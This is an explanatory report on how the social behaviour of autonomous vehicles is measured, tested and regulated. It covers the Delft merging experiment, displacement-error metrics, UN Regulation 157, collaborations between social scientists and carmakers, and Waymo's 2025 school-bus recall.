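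The Perceived Social Intelligence scales cover 20 aspects of a robot's behaviour. One of them, social competence, has four items: social competence, social awareness, strong social skills and social insensitivity. The last is reverse-scored, so a high rating lowers the total. Scarì and colleagues found no standard questionnaire for encounters between AVs and human drivers, and they warn that answers will depend on local custom. They say drivers in Germany customarily let others merge onto the motorway, so an AV that closed the gap might get a worse rating there than in a country without the custom.

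*Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) proposes counting how often a vehicle violates someone else's right of way. Software could do this automatically, and counts are easier to compare between cities than opinions. However, this measure would count as offenders all 126 drivers in Athens who went ahead while somebody else was affecting the priority vehicle, including those who delayed nobody. It would also give a perfect score to an AV that waited at every junction until the street was empty. A better measure would count only violations that made the other person brake or wait, plus the times when the AV did not go although it was clearly its turn.

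### Workload, gaze and smoothness

Workload is the effort a task requires of the person doing it. The usual questionnaire for measuring it is NASA's Task Load Index. Researchers can also give a driver a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measure how much worse she does at it while dealing with the AV. Other methods use heart rate, brain activity, pupil size or blinking.

Situation awareness means that a driver has noticed what matters, understood it and worked out what will happen next. In one common test, researchers freeze a driving simulator without warning and ask the driver about the scene. This gives direct evidence of what the driver knows but interrupts the drive.

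Eye tracking avoids the interruption. In a headset, the direction of a driver's gaze is the sum of two angles:

gaze angle = head rotation + eye rotation

Researchers compare the direction of a driver's gaze with the direction of the other car to work out when she is looking at it. They still have to decide what the looking means, since a long look could come from confusion, curiosity or ordinary care.

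For smoothness, one measure is path irregularity, the amount of unnecessary turning per unit of distance:

path irregularity = Σ (rotation − minimum rotation needed) ÷ path length

A car that makes a 90-degree right turn over 20 metres but first swings 10 degrees to the left must then turn 100 degrees to the right, for a total of 110. The 20 extra degrees give an irregularity of 1 degree per metre. The formula doesn't include speed, so a car that lurches forward and stops three times in a straight line gets a perfect score of zero. Researchers can detect this by measuring jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes. Human movements tend to have low jerk.

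### Distance from a human path

A team can also compare an AV's movement with what a human driver did in the same situation. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two at matching moments, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the formulas:

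ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

Here ŷₜ is the AV's position at step t, yₜ is the human driver's, and T is the number of steps. In this invented example, a human driver slows to let someone merge in front of her, and two AVs face the same situation. The table shows how far each has travelled.

| Time | Human driver | AV A | A's error | AV B | B's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
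| 1 s | 10 m | 10 m | 0 m | 7 m | 3 m |
| 2 s | 18 m | 19 m | 1 m | 15 m | 3 m |
| 3 s | 24 m | 26 m | 2 m | 21 m | 3 m |
| 4 s | 28 m | 32 m | 4 m | 28 m | 0 m |

AV A has an ADE of 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75 metres, and an FDE of 4 metres. AV B has a higher ADE, 2.25 metres, but an FDE of zero. A slows steadily, though less than the human driver did. B drops back sharply, then speeds up in the last second and closes the gap, just as the merging driver may be moving into it. Neither metric captures this difference, and B's FDE is perfect despite the late acceleration.

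The comparison also assumes there is one right path. If the human driver yielded but the AV went first after the other driver waved it on, the error would be large even though nobody had done anything wrong. Researchers who predict movement often make several predictions and score only the closest. Gao and Huang say this is rare in research on social robots, which is more concerned with general patterns of behaviour than with reproducing it exactly.

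Displacement error has also been a poor predictor of how well software drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results for seven driving systems to compare how far their planned paths lay from recorded human ones with how well they drove in a simulator where other cars reacted. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. It was not statistically significant, but seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

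*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that one driving model's plans lay closer to the human path in simulated drives that ended in a collision (median 1.2 metres) than in drives it completed (median 2.0 metres). Since distance from the human path can miss a coming crash, it is unlikely to be sensitive to rudeness.

### The Delft merging experiment

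Scarì and colleagues tried out their framework on a merge, using one measure from each domain. *An Evaluation of the Merging Interaction between Humans and Interaction-Aware Vehicles* (Scarí, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, identifies the controller as the one from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*.

Twenty people took part in pairs. They sat at steering wheels with pedals and wore virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes. They also wore noise-cancelling headphones and were not allowed to talk. The researchers told them they would meet only each other and asked them to drive as they normally would, with a speed limit of 80 km/h.

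Each trial began with the cars under cruise control, so that both reached the merge at planned positions and speeds. At the start of the merging lane, a sign and a sound alerted the drivers that they now had full control. After ten practice runs, each person drove 40 trials in random order, ten in each of four conditions: on the highway or the ramp, and with the other participant or an AV. This gave 200 trials per condition.

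Drivers used buttons on the wheel to report how safe they felt throughout the trial. The researchers measured effort as the total time each driver spent looking at the other car between taking control and the end of the merge. At the end, drivers answered a questionnaire about whether cars of different colours had behaved differently. The participants' cars were yellow and blue, and the AVs were green and grey.

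| Condition | Collisions in 200 trials |
| --- | --- |
| Participant on the highway, human on the ramp | 2 |
| Participant on the ramp, human on the highway | 1 |
| Participant on the highway, AV on the ramp | 5 |
| Participant on the ramp, AV on the highway | 6 |

The difference in collisions between human and AV partners was not statistically significant. When participants were on the highway, merging humans and merging AVs went in front of them about equally often. When participants merged, they went in front of the AV less often than in front of another person (p = 0.024).

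The other measures showed clearer differences. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the AV than at a human-driven car, both on the highway and on the ramp. When the merging car crossed the lane marking, they reported feeling safe less often and unsafe more often if the other car was an AV. The continuous safety traces showed the same trend, but the researchers did not run statistical tests on them.

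Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed differences between the colours, and they rated the size of the difference at 3.75 out of 5 on average. One said the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Another called the AVs "aggressive, reckless". Five of the 13 said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious.

Scarì and colleagues conclude that anyone using only the traditional measures would have judged the AV about as good as a person at merging. The significant difference in who went first is a partial exception, but a developer could not have learned from it that people found the AV hard to read.

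### How much the experiment proves

The collision result is weaker than it looks because each encounter between two participants counted as two trials, one for each person. The 400 human trials in the table therefore represent only 200 encounters, while the 400 AV trials were all separate encounters. If the researchers counted each crash between participants once, there were 3 crashes in 200 encounters between people (1.5%) and 11 in 400 with AVs (2.75%).

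With so few crashes, the data cannot show that the AV was as safe as a human driver. They are compatible with no difference, but also with an AV that crashes two or three times as often. By a standard calculation, a team would need roughly 770 independent encounters with the AV and another 770 with human drivers for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between crash rates of 1% and 3%.

The researchers left the collisions out of the other comparisons because they wanted to study typical encounters. This excluded more of the AV's worst encounters than of the human drivers', so it probably made the AV look slightly better on gaze and perceived safety.

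Gaze is the least certain of the measures. The researchers assumed that more time looking at the other car meant a higher workload. But they measured total seconds, so looking time would rise if merges with the AV took longer, even if drivers divided their attention in the same way. The share of each encounter spent looking would be a fairer comparison. The simulator also had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to check on the other car, and the software counted any gaze beyond 50 degrees as a look at it. Participants said the headset was tiring, so they may have turned their heads less in later trials.

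The colours made it easier for participants to describe each car, but they also let people learn which cars to expect trouble from. One participant said that when a car's colour suggested dangerous behaviour, he would overtake it to get out of its way. By then, his gaze and sense of safety depended on what he expected from the colour as well as on how the car was driving in that trial. The questionnaire then asked directly about colour, which may have prompted people to think of differences. In a repeat, researchers could make all the cars the same colour and ask about each encounter straight afterwards.

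The participants averaged 25.7 years of age, and most were students or researchers at Delft who already knew about AVs and their algorithms. Older or less experienced drivers might have found the AV harder to deal with, or might not have noticed anything. Twenty people is also a small sample, no matter how many trials each person drives.

*Data underlying the MSc. thesis* (Scarì, 2024) is open for anyone to use, so other researchers could recalculate gaze as a share of each encounter or check whether the gap widened as participants learned the colours.

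### A fault of AVs or of this controller

The thesis suggests that current AV algorithms may not fully account for the complexity of interactions with people. The later paper says, more cautiously, that the findings cannot easily be generalised to all controllers. This caution is right, because the experiment tested one controller, whose basic design dates from 2016, in one situation.

The researchers also modified the original controller. They gave it a more realistic model of how a car moves and new limits on acceleration and steering, and then had to retune the weights in its reward. A participant's comment that the AVs "would slow down, skid and crash" sounds more like a problem with tuning or vehicle control than with social understanding. The planner ran on a separate computer connected over a network, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulator may have had small delays.

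The controller's learned model of other drivers may also be at fault. When Siebinga and colleagues tested a model of that general type against natural traffic, it mostly chose the wrong manoeuvre. A planner that keeps predicting the wrong response must keep revising its plan, which would fit the complaints about abrupt changes of speed.

Scarì and colleagues also cite field and simulator studies in which human drivers followed AVs more closely, accepted smaller gaps in front of them or felt more comfortable around them. Drivers in those studies often assumed that AVs were predictable. The Delft participants had not been told about any AVs and judged the cars by their movement. Together, these results suggest that people don't object to AVs as such, and that the problem at Delft was how the AV drove.

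A team could learn more by adding other controllers to the experiment. If a simple AV that held a steady speed attracted no more looks than a human driver, the problem would be in the interaction-aware controller. If all the controllers, even well-tuned ones, did worse than human drivers, the evidence for a general problem would be much stronger.

### Turning a measure into a requirement

Engineers can use a measure as a requirement once it has a threshold. A rule for automated lane changes on motorways is an existing example. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car in motorway traffic at up to 130 km/h. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, explain how it sets the smallest permitted gap to the car behind in the new lane:

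minimum gap = (v_rear − v_AV) × 0.4 + (v_rear − v_AV)² ÷ (2 × 3) + v_AV × 1

Speeds are in metres per second. The 0.4 is the number of seconds the driver behind has to react, provided the AV has been indicating for long enough. The 3 is how hard she then has to brake, in metres per second squared, and the 1 is the gap, in seconds, that should remain at the end. If the AV is travelling at 25 m/s and the car behind at 31 m/s, the minimum distance is 2.4 + 6 + 25, or 33.4 metres.

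Unlike a collision count, the formula limits what the AV may demand of another driver. Elsewhere, the regulation requires the system to "demonstrate anticipatory behaviour in interaction with other road user(s)". This requirement is closer to what a social scientist would ask for, but it gives engineers no number to test against.

Mattas and colleagues then compared the rule with human driving. In 7,832 lane changes recorded on German motorways, 43% of drivers left a smaller gap than the rule allows an AV. A team that let its AV copy a large minority of drivers would therefore have set a looser limit. In simulations of one congested stretch of road, average speed rose when a fifth of the vehicles obeyed the rule, and the number of lane changes stayed about the same. The simulations used a simple model of lane changing and left out lane changes that drivers have to make, such as those needed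 to reach an exit, where a strict gap would cause more trouble.

People's ordinary behaviour is still a useful baseline, though a team has to decide which habits to copy. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, measured it in a large database of everyday driving so that engineers could design AVs that fit in.

When measuring the quality of an interaction, it can help to separate what road users expect others to do from what they think others should do. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) calls these empirical and normative expectations. The paper, from a Waymo-led group that includes Melissa Cefkin, formerly of Nissan, describes good driving, or "Drivership", as driving that meets the expectations road users have of each other. Drivers on a busy German motorway may well expect others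 to cut in with a short gap and still think it wrong. An AV needs to be ready for others to cut in like this, but should not do it itself. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) says the idea can support a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to release.

Requirements based on people's reactions need a human baseline too, because drivers sometimes feel unsafe next to other humans. A team working on merging might write:

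> When the AV joins a motorway from a ramp, the share of drivers who report feeling unsafe as it crosses the lane marking must be no more than five percentage points higher than when a person merges.

Suppose that 10% of drivers feel unsafe when a person merges and 12% when the AV does. With 200 independent encounters of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +8 points. The AV may meet the requirement, but the team has not shown that it does. With 1,000 encounters of each kind, the interval narrows to about −1 to +4.7 points, and the AV passes.

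The test has to be set up this way because a team could meet a requirement of no significant difference from human drivers just by testing very few people. The Delft AV would have met that requirement for collisions.

The five-point margin is a judgement about how much discomfort to impose on other people, so a team cannot derive it from statistics. Interviews with drivers could help the team choose it. The team should also fix the situations, the speeds and the range of participants before seeing any results, since it could otherwise keep only the combinations in which the AV did well.

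### When the measure becomes the target

When developers work to raise an AV's score, the score can rise without the driving getting better. Displacement error is a well-documented case. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe earlier research in which a simple network matched the best results on a standard driving dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or anyone on it. Most recorded driving is steady, so a car that carries on as before stays close to the human path most of the time.

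Later benchmarks are harder to game. One of them, NAVSIM, scores a planned path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, while the surrounding traffic replays a recording. Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance in the simulator where other cars react. But SafeDrive, the system with the best safety marks, came third on NAVSIM and fifth in the simulator. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which the simulator penalises and NAVSIM mostly does not. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because two systems with lower marks for progress than SafeDrive did better in the simulator.

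The human-centred measures have similar weak points. An AV that always stayed far behind other road users would probably draw very few looks and score well on perceived safety. It would also hold up traffic, and people might learn to take advantage of it, as some pedestrians did with the driverless minibuses. A team can guard against this by pairing each measure with one that such driving would worsen, such as perceived safety with the delay to the cars behind.

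Pedestrians can also feel safe when they are not. The flashing headlights that Lee and colleagues tested made pedestrians more willing to cross, but also led to more collisions than the light band did. A developer trying to maximise pedestrians' confidence would have chosen the headlights. Confidence should count in a design's favour only when it is correct, so a test should include encounters where pedestrians should stay on the kerb.

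It also helps to have at least one check that the developers don't control. Interaction analysts could watch video of the encounters that received the best scores, without knowing which software version was driving, and look for people who had to hurry, wait or step aside. If they keep finding such people, the measure needs changing before anyone tunes the car to it again.

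## How social scientists and engineers work together

A blind video check improves an AV only if somebody at the company commissions and pays for it and has the authority to change the software. Social scientists often work without that support or from outside the company.

Fors, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Disrupting Intelligent Mobilities Systems* how designers and developers at Volvo Cars approached social scientists at Halmstad University in Sweden in 2015 to find out what people expected of self-driving cars. The researchers studied people in their cars, had them act out their morning routines, and followed five families for 18 months as they tried out automated driving. They then presented detailed accounts of everyday life at a workshop, but the company's staff needed "hard requirements".

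One interaction designer later called the workshop a "shock". "What can I learn from research papers?" he said. "I fall asleep within five minutes." He would have preferred small "kitchen table meetings", because he kept quiet or stuck to the company's line in big formal ones. Another developer found the research valuable but said it would have no real impact until somebody translated it into a carmaker's working culture.

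### When social scientists join

Eriksson and McConnachie (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, advise companies to involve social scientists as early as possible and keep them involved throughout. At the concept stage, social scientists can find out whether people need the product and what unintended effects it might have. During development they can test it and suggest changes, and after launch they can evaluate its impact.

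This advice is harder to follow when development has no clear early stage. Much of the car industry has moved to agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and revise it as they go. Merat, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Design guidelines for acceptable, transparent, and safe AVs in urban environments*, explain why human factors research fits badly with it. Companies used to write down their requirements at the start and could include findings about pedestrians. Agile teams instead start from user stories, brief notes on what somebody needs from the product.

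Merat and colleagues distinguish three kinds of requirement. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Kind | Meaning | Example at a four-way stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Something the product must do | Move off after a full stop when it is the AV's turn |
| Quality | How well it must do it | At least nine in ten waiting drivers can tell that the AV is about to move |
| Constraint | A limit on the possible solutions | Use only lamps that the lighting rules allow |

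User stories tend to describe functional requirements under ideal conditions, and teams easily overlook quality requirements. Findings about how other people understand the car mostly concern quality, so they are among the first to be left out.

Experiments are also slow. Suppose that every two weeks a team changes how its AV moves off, and a proper experiment with pedestrians takes three months. The results would describe a version about six changes old. Few agile AV teams have a human factors expert, and hiring one for each team is hard to justify because they need one only occasionally. A company could share one expert among several teams and run the same short test on every version. It could save long experiments for questions that will still matter after the version changes, such as whether pedestrians notice early braking.

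Carmakers also pass many of their requirements on to suppliers, so engineers who have never met the researchers may see a finding only as a line in a specification.

### Who translates, and what counts as evidence

At Nissan, the engineers expected formal models from the social scientists, who struggled to supply them. At Volvo, the ethnographers again did most of the translating between the two fields, although social scientists rarely know which details the software can use. Cohen, Stilgoe and colleagues (2020) admit in *A constructive role for social science in the development of automated vehicles* that they need to learn more about how developers see things. An interaction analyst and a prediction engineer would probably make more progress by studying the same ten clips together than in a workshop, and the Volvo designer asked for something close to this.

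The two professions can also draw different data from the same recording. In a study at Nissan, Stayton and colleagues collected about seven hours of video of people riding in a simulated AV, and another seven hours of interviews. An engineer might have timed how long each person waited before taking the wheel. Stayton's team deliberately avoided such measurements and asked how people made sense of what was happening.

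Their simulated car had a remote human supervisor who could help it past obstacles. One participant said in an interview that he held back from taking over because he felt awkward about "taking away their job". If the team had only timed him, his delay would have looked like trust in the car. But 14 participants are too few to show how common that feeling is, and an engineer deciding whether to redesign the system would reasonably want to know. Once the interviews had identified the feeling, a larger study could have measured how many people shared it.

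### Credit and secrecy

Nissan's social scientists gained standing from the light strip because anyone could see it on the concept car, whereas a social scientist who talks a team out of a confusing manoeuvre has no visible result to show for it. University researchers have a different problem. Their careers depend largely on publications, but the Volvo designer didn't want to read the kind of paper they need to publish. Fors and colleagues note that academics, policymakers and companies are each held to their own measures of efficiency, which limits what a partnership can be. Nobody seems to have studied how AV companies credit this kind of work, so it is hard to say how much good advice goes unused.

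Secrecy makes it even harder to study AVs, which is why Brown and colleagues relied on YouTube videos. In a white paper on connected and autonomous vehicles, Michigan State University calls for investment in making data available and standardising it. Cohen and colleagues cite a warning that companies could hold back the safety benefits of AVs by hoarding data.

Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing their recordings, which could help competitors and show people who never agreed to be filmed. But they can still give researchers limited access. In Bern, the companies behind a delivery vehicle let Mlynář and colleagues film and ride along on test drives. A robotaxi company could give researchers its internal records for a few disputed encounters, such as the one with the family at the kerb.

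### Six collaborations compared

| Collaboration | Who took part | What the social scientists produced | Documented change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University class, 2014 | 16 students and their professor, with an anthropologist consulting for Nissan | A report | None in a vehicle |
| Simulated rides, published 2017 | Nissan social scientists and 14 participants | Findings on remote supervision | None in a vehicle |
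| Mixed research team, published 2018 | Ethnographers, data scientists, engineers and designers | Help with an observation app, data analysis and eHMI concepts | How the project gathered and used observations |
| UK workshop, 2018 | About 30 social scientists, with policymakers and industry | Advice and a list of questions | A shared research agenda |
| SHAPE-IT, 2019–2024 | Doctoral researchers at six universities, with industry partners | Guidelines, measurement methods and a template | None in a vehicle |
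| "Patching", from 2015 | Halmstad researchers, Volvo, two Swedish cities and transport planners | Card games, maps and a catalogue of methods | The cities involved residents more closely |

Companies publish so little that a change may still have happened without being documented. By contrast, members of Nissan's permanent group got a light strip onto a concept car and helped write a patent application for the planner. Eriksson and McConnachie suggest that employing social scientists may be the best way to keep them involved throughout, though a company that relies on its own staff draws on fewer disciplines.

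### Research for a carmaker

In autumn 2014, Christina Wasson taught a design anthropology course at the University of North Texas while Brigitte Jordan ran an informal ethnography class for engineers and computer scientists at Nissan's research centre. Wasson's course was a cheap way for Nissan to try out anthropology. In December her students delivered their report, *The Social Life of the Car* (Wasson, Brickle and colleagues, 2014), which lists Jordan as its recipient.

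Jordan told the University of North Texas that engineers working on self-driving cars knew "almost nothing about the experience of drivers and passengers". The project found, among other things, that people in a car often signal eye contact with a slight turn of the head, without looking at each other. That could matter to someone designing a cabin, but it is little help in deciding how the car should cross a junction. Teaching the engineers may have been more useful than the research, because they could use the methods in their own work. Nissan hired Cefkin a few months later, though there is no evidence that the class was the reason.

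Three years later, Nissan's own social scientists examined the company's plan to have remote supervisors help cars that got stuck. Stayton and colleagues wanted to know whether passengers would wait for that help. Each participant took two short rides in a real car surrounded by screens and encountered a construction zone and an accident. To get past, the car had to make a move that would normally be illegal, such as crossing a double yellow line. Participants could take over at any time. Some did so before the car reached the obstacle, others waited until the car had been stopped for a while, and others left everything to the system.

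Many participants distrusted the idea of a stranger controlling their car. Most felt better once they learned that the supervisor only drew a path for the car to follow and did not steer it remotely. One wanted to know the supervisor's name, and another suggested a star rating like Uber's. Several said they would trust the system with their own safety more readily than with that of family or friends. A designer could act on these findings by changing the dashboard message without changing the planner. However, many of the participants were Nissan employees or interns, including some who worked on automated driving, and all of them knew they were safe in a simulator.

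### Ethnographers in research projects

Ethnographers can also influence a project before there is data to translate. In the project described in *Designing for Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (2018), Rothmüller, Rasmussen and Vendelbo-Larsen worked with human factors researchers, data scientists, engineers and virtual reality developers. They helped design and pilot an app for recording observations of traffic. The app was used to build large datasets, and they later helped analyse the results.

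The designers of such an app decide what the dataset can contain. If observers can tap "pedestrian stops" and "pedestrian crosses" but have no button for "waves the car on", the dataset won't show which pedestrians waved. An ethnographer who has watched the junction is well placed to notice the omission. But the app still reduces each encounter to a set of categories, and Rothmüller and colleagues report difficulty reconciling qualitative and quantitative ways of working.

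SHAPE-IT, an EU-funded doctoral network coordinated by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tried to train people who could work across these boundaries. Its partners included BMW, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo, and its students could spend time working with them. The guidelines by Merat and colleagues came out of this network.

Most of these guidelines concern people inside the car. In one of the underlying experiments, 24 people tried three automated driving styles in a motion-based simulator. Two reproduced recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from machine learning. Participants found both human styles more comfortable and natural than the machine-learned one, and the defensive style the most comfortable. A developer could apply this result fairly directly. But the experiment did not measure the reactions of drivers behind the car, who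 might well object to it slowing down for every row of parked vehicles.

One doctoral project addressed the organisational problem by producing a template for a requirements strategy, intended to help agile teams take in human factors knowledge. The template was still a proposal and had not yet been shown to work at a car company, where the researcher planned a detailed case study.

### Workshops and patching

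Eriksson and McConnachie's advice came from a one-day workshop at University College London in April 2018. Around 30 social scientists from 16 institutions attended, and policymakers, companies and funders joined them for the morning only. In the resulting booklet, Eriksson and McConnachie advise companies to budget for research that takes time and to accept criticism. The booklet's only case study of social research changing practice is Rachel Aldred's work on what stops people cycling, which helped to change Transport for London's policy. It includes no comparable success from AVs. The workshop's clearest result was the 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues.

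After the failed workshop at Volvo, the Halmstad researchers stopped presenting papers and made things people could handle. They turned their findings into card games and set up an exhibition at Volvo's in-house conferences. From 2018 they brought in the cities of Gothenburg and Helsingborg and regional public transport planners. The partners wanted different things, since Volvo sold private cars and the cities were trying to reduce car ownership. City staff also felt outnumbered and less able to make themselves heard.

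Fors and colleagues use the term "patching" for their method of reconciling the conflicting aims and assumptions of different organisations. Before the workshop, the ethnographers turn their research into materials such as maps of commuters' daily routines. In the workshop, people from each organisation use the maps to look for interests they share. The researchers then adjust the materials and try again.

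Interviewed afterwards, a mobility expert in Helsingborg said this was the first time in 20 years of work that they had shaken hands with someone from industry. The cities moved from fairly distant consultations with residents towards designing and testing services with them. Volvo, however, reorganised and cut back its human-centred design work on future mobility services, including those with AVs, and concentrated on the car's interior and electrification.

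The evidence for patching comes mainly from its inventors, who also conducted the interviews. It suggests that the method can get organisations talking and can change how a city works, but it doesn't show that a card game can change how a car behaves at a crossing. A team with that aim would need the driving software's engineers to take part.

### What the experts said was missing

Dong and colleagues, working from the engineering side, reviewed the research on socially compliant driving, discussed it with ten experts, and drew up a framework for developing AVs that fit in with other traffic. They then surveyed professionals about the framework.

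The review and the ten interviews produced the list of gaps. The experts thought most current AVs drove too cautiously, could not interpret a wave or a car slowing to give way, and did not adapt to local driving cultures. They also wanted more research on how people change their driving around AVs, how AVs should respond, and how different driving styles would affect traffic across a network.

The researchers kept 90 of the survey's 99 responses, from 29 countries. Forty-nine respondents were researchers, 18 were consultants and seven were policymakers. Only two were developers or technicians at carmakers, and only one respondent lived in the United States. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how much an AV needed each of nine capabilities. Anticipating what others will do ranked first, with an average of 6.29. Balancing several goals at once, such as safety and energy use, ranked second (5.76),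 and managing trade-offs between the AV's benefits and everyone else's ranked third (5.61).

All nine capabilities averaged above 4.8, which Dong and colleagues take as support for their framework. The support is weak because respondents were rating items the researchers had already chosen, and few people would call "user acceptance" unnecessary. Responses were more revealing on which of six capabilities engineers could model mathematically. Respondents ranked balancing several goals first and adapting to local culture and social norms last, so they considered the part of the problem that social scientists know most about the hardest to model mathematically.

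A review by Dong and colleagues shows how little social science about human interaction has reached engineers' models. Of the 68 papers they reviewed in depth, 14 used social value orientation, and a few others added ideas such as courtesy or a tendency to coordinate. Dong and colleagues point out that these concepts have a lot in common, so even the papers that borrow from social psychology use only a small part of it. These counts don't measure how much social science exists, because the review left out studies that dealt only with how people interact with each other and offered no insight into AVs.

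### Better driving, or a say in what AVs are for

Social scientists also disagree about what they should try to achieve. The Nissan group mostly worked on making the car behave better in traffic, and Dong and colleagues want social science for the same purpose. The best argument for this is that people already have to deal with AVs. If a car starts moving just as a family steps off the kerb, fixing the fault helps that family whatever anyone thinks of robotaxis. Engineers have to program or train some behaviour, and without social scientists they will rely on their own assumptions about pedestrians.

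Cohen and colleagues accept that this work is useful but argue that it is not enough. They say developers of new technologies often bring in social scientists late, to study the "implications" or calm public fears about something already decided. Even with a better planner, a perfectly courteous AV could still add to traffic, serve only the richer parts of a city, or be useless to somebody without a smartphone or a bank account. They want social scientists to help decide where AVs should arrive, for whom and in what form.

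Cohen and colleagues make their strongest case about safety, the usual justification for AVs. They point out that simple devices to make drivers keep to existing speed limits would already make roads substantially safer, but manufacturers mostly don't promote them. They also note that the United States took some 70 years after motor vehicles arrived to regulate their safety in a concerted way. By then, cities had grown up around the car. Questions about what AVs are for are therefore more useful early, when a city can still refuse them or ask for something different.

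An engineer could fairly reply that a planning team cannot settle whether a city should have robotaxis, and that a country can have both speed limiters and AVs. Social scientists also have no mandate to decide on the public's behalf, and Cohen and colleagues don't ask for one. They want wider public debate while the technology is still developing, and provisional rules that governments revise as they learn. They say less about what a social scientist with these concerns would do in a development team, beyond helping engineers plan for a wider range of uses.

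Eriksson and McConnachie promise companies products that customers will "accept, adopt, and desire", but they also ask whether full automation is the best way to make roads safer. A company that pays for help with its products may not welcome the conclusion that it isn't.

In Sweden, the partners began with a vision of self-driving cars that would take anyone anywhere on demand. After working through the ethnographers' material, they came to see it as a worst case, a lonely "pod life" with services mainly for high-income families. They instead sketched shared shuttles organised around local needs, such as getting children to football practice. A city can act on a conclusion like that much more easily than a carmaker can. Fors and colleagues do not say that the criticism led Volvo to cut back. Still, research into what AVs are for probably has better prospects with a city or a regulator, and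 with funding that a company cannot withdraw.

The work of social scientists and engineers is harder to separate inside the software. Suppose an AV is waiting at a busy crossing and people keep stepping out. Waiting for all of them favours pedestrians, while edging forward after 20 seconds favours the passenger and the drivers behind. A traffic psychologist can measure how each group reacts, but the measurements cannot establish whose time matters more. If the company chooses the 20-second limit alone, it sets a public priority without outside input. Dong and colleagues, who otherwise write as engineers, say developers should manage such trade-offs with road operators and regulators.

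## Correcting behaviour after deployment, and what regulators require

Some faults appear only after release, when AVs meet people who never agreed to take part in a test. The company learns of them from passenger complaints, police citations, bystanders' videos and its own monitoring. Engineers then have to find the car's record of the encounter, decide whether similar encounters form a pattern, work out the cause, change the software, check the change and send it to the fleet. In the United States, the company may also have to file a recall with NHTSA.

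Waymo's trouble with school buses is an unusually well-documented case. When American school buses stop in the road to let children on and off, they flash red lights and extend a stop sign. In Texas, other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end.

### A courtesy feature that backfired

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down its whole left side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its investigators thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

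Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way. The feature had existed for some time, but it caused this problem only after a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.

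The software had, in effect, responded as if the bus were waiting for the car to move. A human driver who sees the red lights knows that the bus is waiting for children, and that moving out of its way would help nobody. The courtesy feature would probably have worked with a city bus trying to pull out. The new prediction method may also have been better in most situations, but combining it with the courtesy feature caused the problem. A social rule that one team programmed correctly can therefore cause bad behaviour when another team improves a different part of the software, so somebody has to retest it with every release.

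| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September | Waymo sends the August release to most of its cars |
| 22 September | Monitoring picks up the first known case, in which a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then carries on |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
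| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to do so |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo started the update 44 days after the first known case. It did not describe in the recall report how it had checked the fix beforehand. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none went back to a workshop because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. For outsiders, the recall was useful mainly because it explained what had gone wrong.

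No such explanation exists for the car that confused the family at the kerb in *The Halting problem*. School buses are covered by a clear law and backed by a school district with lawyers, and many carry cameras. A pedestrian who misunderstands a car usually has none of these, so companies are under much less pressure to explain what happened.

### Did the fix work?

The Austin school district had video of 19 violations. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), it said five of them occurred after the company's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district wanted Waymo off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m.

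The five late violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the letter suggests, because the cars involved may have been running the old software. The last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish updating its cars until the 17th. The district still had good reason to complain, because it received an assurance before the work was done.

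Waymo refused to stop operating during school hours. A district official told FOX 7 Austin that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers did.

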